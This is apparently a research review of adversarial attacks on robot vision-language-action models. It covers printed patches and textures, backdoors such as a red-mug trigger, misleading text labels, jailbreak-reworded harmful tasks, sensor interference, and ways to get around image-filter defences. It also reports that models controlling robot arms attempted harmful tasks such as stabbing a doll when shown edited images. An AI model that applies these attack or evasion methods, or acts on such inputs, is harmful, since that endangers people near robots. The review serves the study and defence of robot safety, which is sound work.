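Three of the attacks, UADA, UPA and TMA, use patches, and all three come from the 2024 study by Wang, Han and colleagues. UPA is meant to turn the gripper off course, and TMA is meant to produce a chosen action. The simulated tests follow the original code, which pastes the patch into the camera image. Most of the other attacks alter the whole image, add text to the instruction or plant a backdoor during training. A red mug in the scene triggers one of the backdoors.

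| Model | Failed with UADA | Failed with UPA | Failed with TMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| SpatialVLA | 39.5% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| π0-fast | Not applicable | Not applicable | 24.8% |

UADA and UPA need a model that picks each movement from a list of bins, so they can't be used on π0-fast, which doesn't choose movements this way. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's simple bins make that model easier to attack. The three models also differ in their training and design, so the comparison can't confirm this.

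The researchers call these figures attack success rates and define them as one minus the task success rate. A task the robot would have failed anyway therefore counts as a successful attack, which they acknowledge is a problem. *Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, measures how often their own fine-tuned π0-fast fails without an attack, which allows a rough correction.

| LIBERO suite | π0-fast failed with TMA | π0-fast failed with no attack | Difference |
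|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0% | 3.6% | 22.4 points |
| Object | 14.4% | 3.2% | 11.2 points |
| Goal | 15.8% | 11.4% | 4.4 points |
| Long | 42.8% | 39.8% | 3.0 points |

The attack may have had almost no effect on LIBERO-Long, even though it looks strongest there. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, so the differences are only estimates.

Rates for different attacks are also hard to compare, because the benchmark scores some attacks by how often the arm stays still for the whole rollout and others, such as UADA, by how often the task fails. FreezeVLA, which alters the whole image, froze SpatialVLA in 73.3% of rollouts. A frozen arm also fails its task, so FreezeVLA's task failure rate would be at least that high.

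### Counting safety violations instead of failures

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, measured system-level violations instead of task failures. They based their definitions on ISO/TS 15066, an international guideline for robots that work near people. Their benchmark, ANNIE-Bench, has nine scenarios in the ManiSkill simulator, three for each of three levels of violation:

- critical, when a gripper holding a dangerous tool comes too close to a person
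- dangerous, when the gripper or an object moves too fast near a person, or the robot lets go too early
- risky, when the robot touches something it should not

The critical level, for example, requires

$$\lVert x_t^{gripper} - x_t^{human} \rVert_2 > T_{critical}$$

at every time step, where each $x_t$ is a position and $T_{critical}$ is the minimum safe distance. The simulator knows both positions, so it can check the rule automatically.

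The researchers also generated 2,400 sequences of images and actions for training and testing attacks. Their attack uses a separate network, trained on about 240 sequences per scenario, to compute from each frame a change $\Delta a_t$ to the robot's action $a_t$. The attack then adjusts the pixels of the camera image until the policy outputs roughly $a_t + \Delta a_t$, so the attacker must control the camera signal.

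The targets were two small policies, ACT and Baku, with 20 test sequences per scenario. Averaged over the nine scenarios, the attack caused a violation in 50% of cases for ACT and 66% for Baku. The paper's text gives average rates of 52% for critical, 67% for dangerous and 50% for risky violations, but the figures in its results table average 72%, 52% and 50%. The table lists no violation rate without an attack. The closest baseline is a test in which the researchers pushed the robot in random directions, which caused violations in 10% of cases. An attack built on a substitute model and transferred to ACT also caused violations in only 10% of cases.

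Violations and task failures did not always occur together. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack caused violations in 70% of cases but cut task success by only a fifth. The attack reduced ACT's success at placing a cup on a plate to zero, but caused violations in only 20% of cases.

The attack responds to each new frame and the simulator checks physical outcomes, which suggests live rollouts. However, the paper calls its test cases "sequences" and does not make clear whether each attacked action determined the next image. In the trial on a real arm, the attacked actions did not determine the next image, because the researchers attacked recorded sequences and replayed the resulting movements.

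### Misleading labels and impossible instructions

*VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, is a robustness benchmark of 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. Half of its tests add misleading words to the image, such as "bottle" on a cup or "open" on a drawer the robot should close. The other half give the robot an impossible instruction, such as to pick up a "red blue cup".

The robot tasks are live rollouts in two simulators, LIBERO and VLABench. The driving tasks are still-image tests on recorded frames from nuScenes, a collection of real drives. In both, software draws the words onto the image after the camera captures it. The words may look like a label on an object, but they do not tilt with the object or disappear behind the gripper. A language model proposes the words, and the method picks those likely to cause errors.

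If $S_{clean}$ and $S_{attack}$ are the task success rates without and with the change, the two scores for robot tasks are

$$A_{image} = \frac{S_{clean}-S_{attack}}{S_{clean}}, \qquad A_{instruction} = \frac{S_{attack}}{S_{clean}}.$$

In LIBERO, false object labels reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 72.5% to 31.0%, so $A_{image}$ is 57.2%. Contradictory object descriptions reduced it from 72.5% to 55.0%, so $A_{instruction}$ is 75.9%.

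The benchmark paper averages such figures with the driving results, getting 38.9% for images and 64.0% for instructions, and concludes that instruction attacks do more damage. But for robot tasks the two formulas count opposite outcomes, since the image score rises when the robot fails and the instruction score rises when it carries on as usual. A robot that completely ignored its instructions would score 100% on the instruction measure, even if it only picked up the right cup.

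The driving results probably come from very few cases. All six rates, from 22.2% to 66.7%, are multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine or 18 cases each, although the benchmark lists between 100 and 600 episodes. If the highest rate is six out of nine, its 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 88%.

One result needed live rollouts. When OpenVLA completed a task despite misleading words, it took about 21 more steps on average.

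### Still images of difficult scenes

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested vision-language models on about 7,200 still images of scenes that are hard to see for ordinary physical reasons. The images are a mixture of examples from existing datasets, edited pictures and new photographs. Each has one or more of 16 difficulties, which belong to four groups:

- material, such as transparent or heavily patterned surfaces
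- viewpoint, such as objects that are tiny or partly out of the frame
- lighting, such as glare or deep shadow
- geometry, such as objects that are stacked or hidden behind others

The models answer multiple-choice questions or mark the location of an object. None of their answers moves a robot, and no attacker chooses the images.

The best of the 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini-3.1 scored 44.8%. The researchers limited every answer to 64 tokens, which may have held back models that normally reason at length. OpenAI and Google have both since released stronger models.

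These scores don't show how much the difficult conditions matter, because the questions might be hard even in a clear picture. A smaller test compares scores on the same questions before and after editing the image. Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and InternVL3.5 models fell from 10.0% to 9.9%. InternVL3.5 had the smallest drop because its score was already very low, so a small drop is not always a sign of robustness.

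Wu and colleagues also found that hidden and stacked objects did the most harm when the model had to locate something, while materials and viewpoints often did more harm on planning questions. An attacker or tester could use this to choose what to try, but a closed-loop test would be needed to show whether the robot recovers after getting a clearer view.

### Scene changes without an attacker

Other benchmarks run a robot through live tasks in altered scenes, without searching for the worst alteration. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models with seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three of the models under four of the changes.

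| Model | Original scene | New background textures | New object layout | Moved camera | New starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

Ordinary textures on the table and surroundings lowered OpenVLA's score by 51 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only five. An ordinary pattern is therefore especially important as a control when testing attacks on OpenVLA.

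Fei and colleagues also looked separately at adding distracting objects and moving the target object. For five models, including π0, the added objects barely lowered success, but moving the target lowered it a lot. An attacker might therefore do more harm by sliding the bowl to one side than by painting something next to it.

Newer models do better on some of these changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.2% of rollouts with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout.

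*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, 2024) varies 20 tasks in 14 ways, including by changing the colour, texture and size of objects. Success fell by 30% to 50% across the individual changes and by more than 75% when several occurred together. The project provides files for 3D-printing the objects, so other teams can repeat the tests on real robots.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) expanded this to 28 tasks and 19 changes, and tested ACT and π0.5. Two of the changes give new textures to the object the robot handles and to the object that receives it. Tex3D and UniTexture paint the same surfaces, so the benchmark could supply ordinary textures as controls for such attacks.

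Average success over ordinary changes is a poor guide to the worst case. If a robot always succeeds with nine textures and always fails with a tenth, its average is 90%, but an attacker who finds the tenth can make it fail every time.

### Harmful instructions and disturbed sensors

*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) changes the instructions but not the scene. It gives vision-language models 1,350 harmful tasks, such as setting fire to the curtains, in 45 rooms of the household simulator AI2-THOR. Six jailbreak methods, which disguise or reword a request to get past a model's refusals, turn these tasks into another 8,100 instructions. The agent makes a plan from what it sees, and an adapter converts the whole plan into simulator commands.

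The benchmark scores recognition, planning and execution separately, and the scores can differ greatly. When told to damage the environment, an agent using Grok produced a valid plan in 88.4% of cases but carried it out in only 12.2%, so scoring the plans alone would have overstated how often the agent caused the damage.

Low execution rates don't always mean an agent is safe. GLM, another of the five models, was bad at finishing tasks in general. It carried out 4.67% of instructions to damage the environment and the same share of harmless instructions.

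*Phantom Menace* tests interference with the robot's sensors. Six of the attacks target cameras and two target microphones. In their Real-Sim-Real method, Lu and colleagues recorded or modelled the effects of real devices, such as lasers, projectors and ultrasonic speakers. They then reproduced these effects at three strengths in LIBERO and used the settings they found in simulation on a real arm. All the simulated tests are closed-loop, and the study lists each model's success without an attack.

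The strongest laser attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero in every suite. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 87.8% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts but only 5.6% of LIBERO-Object rollouts, so its average across suites would misrepresent its performance on both.

The researchers report strong agreement between simulation and reality, but light projection is a clear exception. In simulation, the strongest projection lowered π0's average success rate only from 94.2% to 91.2%. On the real arm, π0 succeeded in all ten trials without the projected light and in one of ten with it. Ten trials is a small sample, but the upper end of the 95% interval for success under attack is about 45%, still far below the simulated 91.2%. The real task and training data also differed from those in simulation, so the way the light was simulated may not be the only cause of the gap.

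### The combination that is missing

The table compares the eight benchmarks. "Optimised" means that someone searched for a change that would cause errors.

| Benchmark | Closed-loop? | Attacker changes an object in the scene? | Optimised? | Models | Metric | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLA | Yes | Only to trigger a backdoor | Yes | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0-fast | Failed, frozen or redirected rollouts | Yes, including a printed patch |
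| ANNIE-Bench | Probably | No, camera pixels | Yes | ACT, Baku | Safety violations | Replayed recordings |
| *VLA-RISK* | Robot tasks only | No, words on the image | Words selected | OpenVLA, π0, OpenEMMA | Change in success or driving path | No |
| RoboStressBench | No | No attacker | No | 16 vision-language models | Correct answers | No |
| LIBERO-Plus | Yes | No attacker | No | Ten VLA models | Task success | No |
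| The Colosseum | Yes | No attacker | No | Five robot-arm models | Task success | Printable objects |
| AGENTSAFE | One plan, then execution | No, instructions | Jailbreak wording | Five vision-language models | Refusals, plans and executed tasks | No |
| Real-Sim-Real | Yes | No, sensor signals | Strength and settings only | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast | Task success | Yes, ten trials per condition |

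None of these benchmarks combines closed-loop testing, an altered object in the scene and an attacker who adapts to the model under test. RedVLA comes closest, because it moves ordinary objects in response to each robot's path, but it doesn't optimise their surfaces. The second CARLA leaderboard that Wong, Li and colleagues proposed could combine all three for driving if someone built it.

Individual attack studies do combine these features. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, wraps an optimised pattern around a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and places it randomly in each rollout, within view of at least two cameras. But each study tests its own attack on its own choice of models.

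The adapting attacker matters because a fixed set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. For example, UADA caused far fewer failures on SpatialVLA than on OpenVLA. SpatialVLA may be more robust, or UADA may just suit OpenVLA, the model it was designed to attack. A benchmark could distinguish between these explanations by letting attackers design a new pattern for each model and giving every attacker the same number of trial rollouts. Colosseum V2 would be a good starting point because it already changes object textures in live rollouts.

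### How to read a score

The first correction is to subtract failures that happen without an attack. OpenVLA's task success rate dropped from 72.5% to 31.0% with false labels, so the attack added 41.5 percentage points of failure. For the same rollouts, AttackVLA's formula would give an attack success rate of 69.0%, and the formula in *VLA-RISK* gives 57.2%.

An ordinary object or pattern can also cause failures, as the plain tablecloth did in *RefCloth*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 86.0% for a black-box patch against OpenVLA. The rate, measured the same way, is 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised one. Ordinary failures therefore account for 23.5 of the 86.0 points, an unoptimised patch adds 16, and the optimisation accounts for at most 46.5.

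The clean and attacked rollouts should also start from the same states. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that π0's success rate without an attack ranged from 57% to 70% across experiments, because each used a different small set of tasks and episodes. If a study measured its clean rate on one set and its attacked rate on another, it could report a 13-point drop from an attack that had no effect.

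Even with matched starts, a small number of rollouts leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent rollouts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 25 successes in 50 rollouts, this is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts. Colosseum V2 runs 200 for each combination of task and change, which gives a margin of about 7 points. *DIVA* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants and runs each one once. Its 1,599 camera variants give a margin of about 2.5 points.

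Comparing two rates adds the uncertainty of both. Suppose the robot succeeds in 25 of 50 clean rollouts and 16 of 50 attacked ones. If the two sets are unrelated, the drop is 18 points with a margin of 19, so it could be due to chance. Now suppose the rollouts are pairs with the same starting states, and that in ten pairs only the clean rollout succeeded and in one pair only the attacked rollout did. The margin for the drop is then

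$$\frac{1.96}{50}\sqrt{(10+1)-\frac{(10-1)^2}{50}} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 points, and the same drop is good evidence that the attack worked.

The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable near 0% and 100%. ANNIE-Bench reports violations in every test sequence for some scenarios. For 20 violations in 20 sequences, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as low as 83%.

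None of these margins covers the choice of tasks or patterns, both of which changed the results in *RefCloth*.

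## Trials with printed objects and real robots

Unlike a pattern in a simulator, a printed pattern does not keep the exact colours the attacker computed or stay exactly where the attacker put it. Four teams that study attacks on robot arms printed their patterns and tried them on real arms. The table compares each result with the closest simulated figure from the same study. "Failed" means the robot did not complete the user's task, and "redirected" means it completed the attacker's task instead.

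| Attack | Robot | Printed object | Real trials | Real result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tex3D texture | Franka Panda | Objects the arm handles | 100 per task | 66.8–67.6% failed | 80.8–88.1% failed |
| Flat patch, tested alongside Tex3D | Franka Panda | Patch | 100 per task | 40.8–50.8% failed | 63.4–100% failed |
| Texture from *Beyond the Patch* | Fetch | Cube and cylinder | 120 in all | 68.3% failed | 83.4% failed |
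| TMA patch from *AttackVLA* | Franka Emika | Patch | 200 | 42.5% failed | 24.8% failed |
| TRACO patch | SO-101 | Patch on a wall | 15 | 53.3% redirected | 50.8% redirected |
| Recorded-target patch, tested alongside TRACO | SO-101 | Patch on a wall | 15 | 26.7% redirected | 36.0% redirected |

### Painted objects and flat patches on a Franka arm

Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects in their pick-and-place tasks. The arm used a single colour camera. When the researchers varied the position of the attack, the failure rate hardly changed with Tex3D but varied by ten points with the flat patch.

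The flat patch was weak partly because of how it was made. When the researchers optimised it with expectation over transformations, it caused 49.8% to 56.6% of trials to fail, six to nine percentage points more than before. Failure rates with the texture were still at least ten points higher.

The number of trials behind each figure determines whether the texture's ten-point lead could be chance. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit an average over five tasks with 100 trials each. With 500 trials per condition, the margin of error for the difference is about six points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. With only 100, the margin would be 13 points, more than the lead itself.

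The paper's main text does not identify the policy that controlled the real arm or give the arm's failure rate with ordinary printed objects. In simulation, the four policies failed on average in 2.8% to 24.1% of clean rollouts. If the real arm failed in a quarter of its clean trials, the texture would have added about 42 percentage points to the failure rate, not 67. The missing rate matters less when comparing the texture with the flat patch, because ordinary failures should affect both.

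### Cubes, cylinders and changing light

Lee and colleagues tested their textures on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, fitted here with a camera on its wrist. The robot had to reach a soup can in one setting and a plain cube in the other. They placed a printed adversarial cube or cylinder nearby and ran 30 trials with each, combining five starting poses of the arm with six poses of the object. The robot counted as reaching an object if its gripper came within 10 centimetres of it and no other object was closer. It did not have to grasp anything.

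| Target and adversarial object | Drawn to the object, simulated | Drawn to the object, real | Failed, simulated | Failed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Soup can, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Cube, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| Cube, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 85.4% | 63.3% |

On average, both rates were 15 percentage points lower in the real trials than in simulation. The drop is clear only where the target was a cube. The 95% interval for the real failure rate with the adversarial cube there is 41% to 77%, below the simulated 83.0%. Where the target was the soup can, the intervals for both objects include the simulated rates, so chance could explain the smaller drops.

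The paper lists no real-world trials with unpatterned cubes or cylinders, so the texture may not have caused all of the failures. The share of trials in which the gripper went to the adversarial object is better evidence of the texture's effect, since a robot looking for a soup can has little reason to approach a cube. This evidence is weaker when the target is also a cube, because the robot might confuse it with any other cube.

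The researchers also made the attack harder by moving the adversarial object during the trial, hiding 40% to 70% of it, or changing the lighting.

| Condition | Drawn to the object, soup-can setting | Failed, soup-can setting | Drawn to the object, cube setting | Failed, cube setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still and in full view | 60–73% | 73–77% | 50–53% | 60–63% |
| Moved during the trial | 47% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
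| Partly hidden | 43% | 57% | 37% | 50% |
| Three levels of dim light | 50–53% | 67–70% | 47–50% | 60–63% |
| Two levels of bright light | 53–57% | 73% | 50–53% | 67% |
| Changing light from an LED monitor | 37% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Fluctuating light weakened the attack about as much as hiding half of the object. Steady light made little difference to the failure rate, as the gap between 73% and 67% is two trials in 30. Results were similar in simulation, where the failure rate was 81.1% in normal light, 72.2% in dim light and 84.7% in bright light. The attack still drew the gripper to a partly hidden object in more than a third of trials, so it may not need a clear line of sight to the object.

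### A patch that seemed stronger on the real arm

Li and colleagues printed the TMA patch they had used in simulation and placed it in front of a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast. In one illustrated trial, the arm crashed into a rubbish bin. The patch caused failures in 42.5% of real trials, compared with 24.8% of simulated ones, although Li and colleagues conclude that attacks were less effective on the real robot than in simulation.

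The higher figure may just mean that the real tasks were harder. The main text doesn't give the ordinary model's failure rate on the real arm without the patch. However, a version of π0-fast that the researchers had backdoored failed 40% of real trials when nothing triggered the backdoor. If the ordinary model fails about as often, the patch added two or three points, which is within the seven-point margin of error for 200 trials. The trial therefore can't show that the patch had any effect.

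The backdoor results differ just as much. One backdoor froze the simulated arm in 94% of rollouts and the real arm in 20%. However, the trigger was a red dot in the image in simulation and a blue cube on the table in the real trials. Another backdoor made the arm carry out a chosen sequence of movements in 48% of simulated rollouts and 50% of real trials. An attacker who can only place objects could not carry out either attack.

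### Eight successes against four

Ye and colleagues used printed patches to try to make an SO-101, a small low-cost arm, pick up a watch when the user had asked for a toy bee. The arm ran a GR00T policy adapted to it. Without a patch, it picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. The researchers tested two patches, each fixed to the same place on a wall. With the TRACO patch, optimised with feedback from rollouts, the robot picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials. With the older method's patch, which used recorded targets, it did so in 4 of 15.

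They suggest that feedback can make printed patches stronger. The patches succeeded 12 times in 30 trials. If both were equally good, those 12 successes would fall at random between two groups of 15, and the probability that $k$ of them fell in TRACO's group would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{15}{k}\binom{15}{12-k}}{\binom{30}{12}}.$$

Adding the probabilities for $k = 8$ to $k = 12$ gives 0.132. A result at least as lopsided in favour of the older method is equally likely, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided $p$ of 0.26. Two equally good patches would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so these trials do not establish which is better. With the same success rates, $p$ would still be above 0.05 with twice as many trials and would fall to about 0.02 with three times as many.

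The evidence that the TRACO patch has some effect is much stronger. There were eight successes in 15 trials with the patch, compared with none in 15 without a patch ($p \approx 0.002$). The researchers list no trials with a random printed patch, although random patches never redirected GR00T in simulation.

The 53.3% success rate on the real robot is also close to the 50.8% that the TRACO patch achieved against GR00T in LIBERO, but the LIBERO rollouts used different tasks and a different arm. The real-robot rate comes from only 15 trials, 8 of them successful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 79%, so a large loss of strength could easily go unnoticed.

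### Signs in front of a small car and a robot arm

Burbano and colleagues tested the optimised signs from *CHAI* on a small robotic car as well as on images and a simulated drone. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), they ran the car tests in a campus building, where the signs worked in both good and bad light. They still planned to test other conditions, such as heavy rain. The car was a separate agent with no simulated version, so its results can't show how the 92% success rate in AirSim would change on a real drone.

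The study by Samarakoon and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, published in August 2026, has 5,670 trials, by far the most of any described here. It is a still-image test in which three models saw only photographs of physical objects and wrote down what a robot arm should do. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), a news article in Arabic, describes it as a test in which researchers put printed sheets in front of a robot arm. The sheets and the arm were real, but the arm never moved.

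The number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. Sixty of the photographs show an attacker's note, and the other three show a harmless "Have a nice day!". The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten answers to one question are far from ten independent trials. GPT-4o followed the attacker's note in 27.0% of 1,800 answers. The margin of error would be two points if all those answers were independent, but 11 points if answers to the same photograph always agreed, since there would then be only 60 independent results.

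The content of the notes mattered too. Notes presented as coming from an authority, such as a system update or a safety rule, worked on all three models, as did instructions not to use the correct basket. A few large words lose little when printed, so signs may be easier to transfer to a real robot than patterns that depend on exact colours.

### Edited camera images

In November 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests robots, published an experiment called RoboSpoof. According to Arab48, which draws on a report by CNET, two Anthropic models, two OpenAI models and one Google model each controlled a pair of robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The researchers gave them five harmful tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two dangerous chemicals.

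In each trial, the model saw real camera images, blurred ones or ones that the researchers had edited to make the scene look harmless. In the edited images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot and the chemicals had ordinary drink labels. The researchers ran every combination 12 times, for a total of 900 trials. ASCII's Japanese news article *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする* (2026) reports that the models attempted the harmful task in 81 of the 300 trials with real images, 263 of the 300 with blurred ones and 291 of the 300 with edited ones.

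These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they do not measure attacks with physical objects. Software made the changes after the cameras captured the scene, and the researchers supplied the harmful instructions. An attacker could put a false label on a bottle of bleach but could not make a doll look like an apple to three cameras at once. Stabbing an apple is harmless, so the 97% rate shows that the models acted on what the camera images showed, not that they would stab something they identified as a child.

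The blurred images are more relevant to simulation. Attempts more than tripled when the images were blurred to imitate a poorly focused camera, even though the blur hid no objects. A simulator that renders coarse or blurry scenes might therefore make a model look less cautious than it would be with a good camera.

### What happens between the file and the camera

A printed pattern goes through several changes before it reaches the policy. Let $c$ be a colour in the attacker's file. The printed surface reflects a share $r(c)$ of the light that falls on it. If $L$ is the strength of that light, $e$ the camera's exposure and $f$ the camera's processing, the value in the image is roughly

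$$I = f\big(e\,L\,r(c)\big).$$

Printing limits $r$. If black ink reflects 5% of the light and white paper reflects 85%, the difference between them is 80% of the full range, so printing removes a fifth of the pattern's contrast. Printers also shift some colours more than others, and a glossy surface adds bright reflections that move as the camera moves.

The effect of light depends on how the camera adjusts to it. If the light halves and the camera doubles its exposure, the image stays about the same. This may be why steady dim or bright light made little difference to Lee and colleagues' attack. Light from a changing monitor can fall unevenly on the object and change faster than the camera adjusts. Cameras also correct colours, remove noise and compress the image, and each of these steps can erase the fine detail that makes some patterns work.

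Attackers can prepare for some of the changes in how a printed object looks to a robot. Ye and colleagues printed a chart of known colours, photographed it with the robot's camera and fitted a cubic formula to the differences between the known and photographed colours. They used the formula during optimisation to predict how each printed colour would look to the robot. An outsider would need the same or a similar camera, and the formula may not hold in different light. Lee and colleagues instead varied the lighting at random during optimisation, but they still attribute the weaker results on the real robot to lighting, shadows and print quality.

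Placement changes the pattern's shape in the image. For a flat patch, a $3 \times 3$ matrix $H$ describes the change. It takes a point $(u, v)$ on the patch to a point $(x, y)$ in the camera image:

$$\lambda \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = H \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale factor. Moving or tilting the patch changes $H$. If a 224-pixel-wide image covers one metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, and a patch two centimetres out of place shifts by four or five pixels. Expectation over transformations protects a pattern against the shifts it samples, which fits the improvement in Chen and colleagues' flat patch. Experimenters can also place a patch to the millimetre, while an attacker in someone else's kitchen may have to guess where the camera will be.

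Some of the gap comes from the robot rather than the image, because real arms slip, wear out and overheat. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports on an earlier Robocurve experiment in which 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Robocurve counted 22 of those as failed attempts. In a study of attacks, a similar number of breakdowns would add about seven points to the failure rate, and a researcher who ran no trials without the adversarial pattern could wrongly attribute those failures to the pattern.

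### One room and one set of prints

More trials would narrow the margins of error, but they would not make up for testing in a single laboratory. Running one printed patch 1,000 times gives a precise result for that patch, arm and room, but another printer might make a weaker copy, and another camera might record the same copy differently. The results also depend on the policy, which each team adapted to its own robot and tasks.

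The order of the trials can also bias the results. If a team runs all its clean trials in the morning and all its attacked ones in the afternoon, changes in daylight and motor temperature may account for some of the difference. Shuffling the trials with clean, random and optimised prints would spread these effects evenly.

Several laboratories could then print the same files and repeat the test on their own robots and in matching simulated scenes. The variation between laboratories would show how far to trust a simulated failure rate for an untested robot.

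## Testing agents that have defences

A pattern built against an undefended agent may stop working once the agent has a defence, but an attacker who learns of the defence can build a new pattern. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the pattern against the whole defended agent. It also measures how well the agent performs when nobody attacks it, because a robot that never moved would resist every pattern but could not do its task.

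### An attacker who knows the defence

Suppose the defence $g$ is a filter on the camera image and $F$ is the policy. With $R$ the renderer, $x$ the altered object, $c_t$ the viewing conditions and $y$ the correct output, the adaptive attacker looks for

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathcal{L}(F(g(R(x, c_t))),\, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the agent's error. A weaker test optimises $x$ against $F$ alone and switches the filter on afterwards.

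Some filters make a weakness harder to find without removing it. If a filter rounds every colour to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the pattern usually leaves the filter's output unchanged, so the attacker's gradient is zero. A common workaround is to run the filter normally but treat its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this and similar workarounds to compare defences. Its test set had 1,192 scanned 3D objects in 176 categories, and each object had an adversarial patch on its surface. The standard attack in the table, MeshAdv, optimises the patch over many viewpoints. The adaptive attack targets the classifier and the defence together.

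| Defence | Correct with no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 83.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Smoothing of noisy areas | 85.9% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| Blanking out suspected patches | 88.0% | 7.5% | 80.7% |
| Training on patched images | 87.3% | 7.3% | 59.8% |
| Moving the camera to look again | 88.9% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

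Under the standard attack, blanking out patches looks as good as training on them. The adaptive attack separates the two by 21 percentage points.

The first column matters because a defence can cost more than it saves. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of clean rollouts and 10% of attacked ones, and a defence changes these rates to 60% and 50%. If a share $q$ of rollouts is attacked, the defence raises overall success only when

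$$60 - 10q > 90 - 80q,$$

which means $q$ must be above 43%. The threshold would be lower if failures under attack were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

Control software that overrules a misled model, such as the GPS rules in the driving agent TCP, is also a defence. A full test would let the attacker optimise against those rules too.

### Training on attacked scenes

Adversarial training adds attacked scenes to an agent's training data. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the question-answering agent PACMAN on their altered objects and another on objects covered in random noise. They then adapted the attack to the defence by building new textures against each copy.

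On 110 questions in five houses, accuracy under attack was 5.67% for the original agent, 8.49% for the copy trained on noise and 23.56% for the copy trained on attacks. The copy trained on attacks also did best when the test objects had random noise on them, with 38.87% correct against 32.90% for the copy trained on noise. The study gives no accuracy for the trained copies in unaltered houses, so it is unknown whether the training made them less accurate there.

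In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder, alternating between attack and defence. The attack step adjusts a patch to push the encoder's features away from those of the clean image and disrupt their match with the words of the instruction. The defence step then adjusts the encoder so that the patched image gives nearly the same features as the original encoder gave for the clean one.

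A second training goal keeps the features of clean images close to their original values, which should protect the robot's ordinary performance. The method also restarts the patch from random noise at regular intervals, so that the encoder learns to ignore more than one pattern.

Xu and colleagues report that the retrained model resisted both their own attack and older untargeted patches better than before. To find out whether this kind of defence has removed the weakness, testers need to rebuild the patches against the retrained encoder, because patches built against the original encoder show only whether an old attack still transfers. Training on flat patches also may not protect a robot from a painted bowl, because the bowl's shape in the image changes as the gripper turns it.

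### Filtering the camera image

Filters are easy to add because they need no retraining. Chen and colleagues tested four against the Tex3D attack: JPEG compression, added noise, median blurring and a reduced number of colour levels. With these filters, OpenVLA still failed between 86.6% and 87.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 88.1% without them. Tex3D's smooth patterns may have little fine detail for a filter to remove.

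Chen and colleagues describe no attack tuned to these filters. This would be a serious gap if the filters had worked, but they failed even against an attack that was not tuned to them, and a tuned attack could only do better. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that simple image processing could not suppress a patch attack.

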